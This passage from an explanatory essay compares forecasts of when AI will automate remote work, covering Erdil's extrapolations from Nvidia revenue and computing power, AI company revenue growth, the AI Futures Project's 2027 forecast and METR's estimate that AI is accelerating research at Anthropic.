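Erdil then extrapolates the revenue of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies buy. Its annualised revenue was about $160 billion in early 2025, so reaching $20 trillion would take almost seven doublings, which he estimates would take seven to eight years at the recent exponential rate. Since early 2023, however, annualised revenue had grown roughly linearly, by $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which he considers far too pessimistic.

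He settled on a curve between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.43 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, seven take about 26 years. His own median forecast for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. He expected a slowdown partly because internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast.

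He reached a similar date by looking at computing power. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. By that standard, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched about four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years they will match the brains of about ten times the human population.

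In the first year, Nvidia's revenue grew roughly as he expected. The company reported a rise of 73%, from $39.3 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 to $68.1 billion in the quarter ending in January 2026. Revenue would have grown by about 90% on his exponential path and about 50% on the straight line. If growth continued at 73% a year, revenue would reach $20 trillion in late 2033.

AI companies' own revenue has grown much faster. In a podcast published by Epoch AI, Erdil recalls predicting in late 2023 that leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. If the $100 billion that Todd counted tripled every year, it would reach $2 trillion in less than three years and $20 trillion in less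 than five. If growth slows as Erdil expects, reaching those totals will take far longer. Revenue is easier to measure than impressiveness, but a forecaster still has to choose whose revenue to project, how fast it will grow and what total to use as the endpoint.

Another weakness of forecasting from Nvidia's revenue is that companies buy chips because of what they expect AI to earn later. If striking demonstrations make investors too optimistic, chip sales will rise too, and a forecast based on those sales will contain the bias Erdil wanted to avoid. Customer spending on AI services is less affected by this problem.

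Erdil's median timelines have also kept getting shorter. He gave 40 years in 2023 and 30 in the podcast for AI that could do any remote job, then in April 2025 gave about 20 for full automation of remote work. His colleague Matthew Barnett asks in the podcast why he doesn't "update all the way", since someone who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Erdil replies that he has not revised his view often enough to show a bias. That was a fair answer in early 2025, but faster revenue growth since then makes it less convincing.

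### If AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project expects change much sooner. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a lot. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group argues that payments and employment lag, and will look ordinary until AI speeds up AI research. Suppose AI became able to do all remote work by the end of 2027. If revenue had kept tripling each year from the $100 billion of July 2026, it would have reached about $520 billion by then, or 2.6% of Erdil's $20 trillion. Someone watching only revenue would think full automation was still years away, so low revenue today can't refute the group's forecast.

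The forecast relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one company. METR published such an estimate for Anthropic that month, after an 11-week investigation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

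Erdil doubts that faster research will feed on itself in this way. He thinks AI research also needs experiments, which require computing power and data that automated researchers can't supply just by thinking, however many there are. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold within a decade without matching growth in computing power. Twice the previous pace is far below a tenfold speedup, but METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

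The AI Futures Project forecasts capability, so its forecast for 2027 and the economists' forecasts for jobs could both be right. AI would then outperform experts at nearly everything, and about three in five American adults would still be working or looking for work in 2030. If Amodei is right instead, unemployment should be well on its way to 10% by then.
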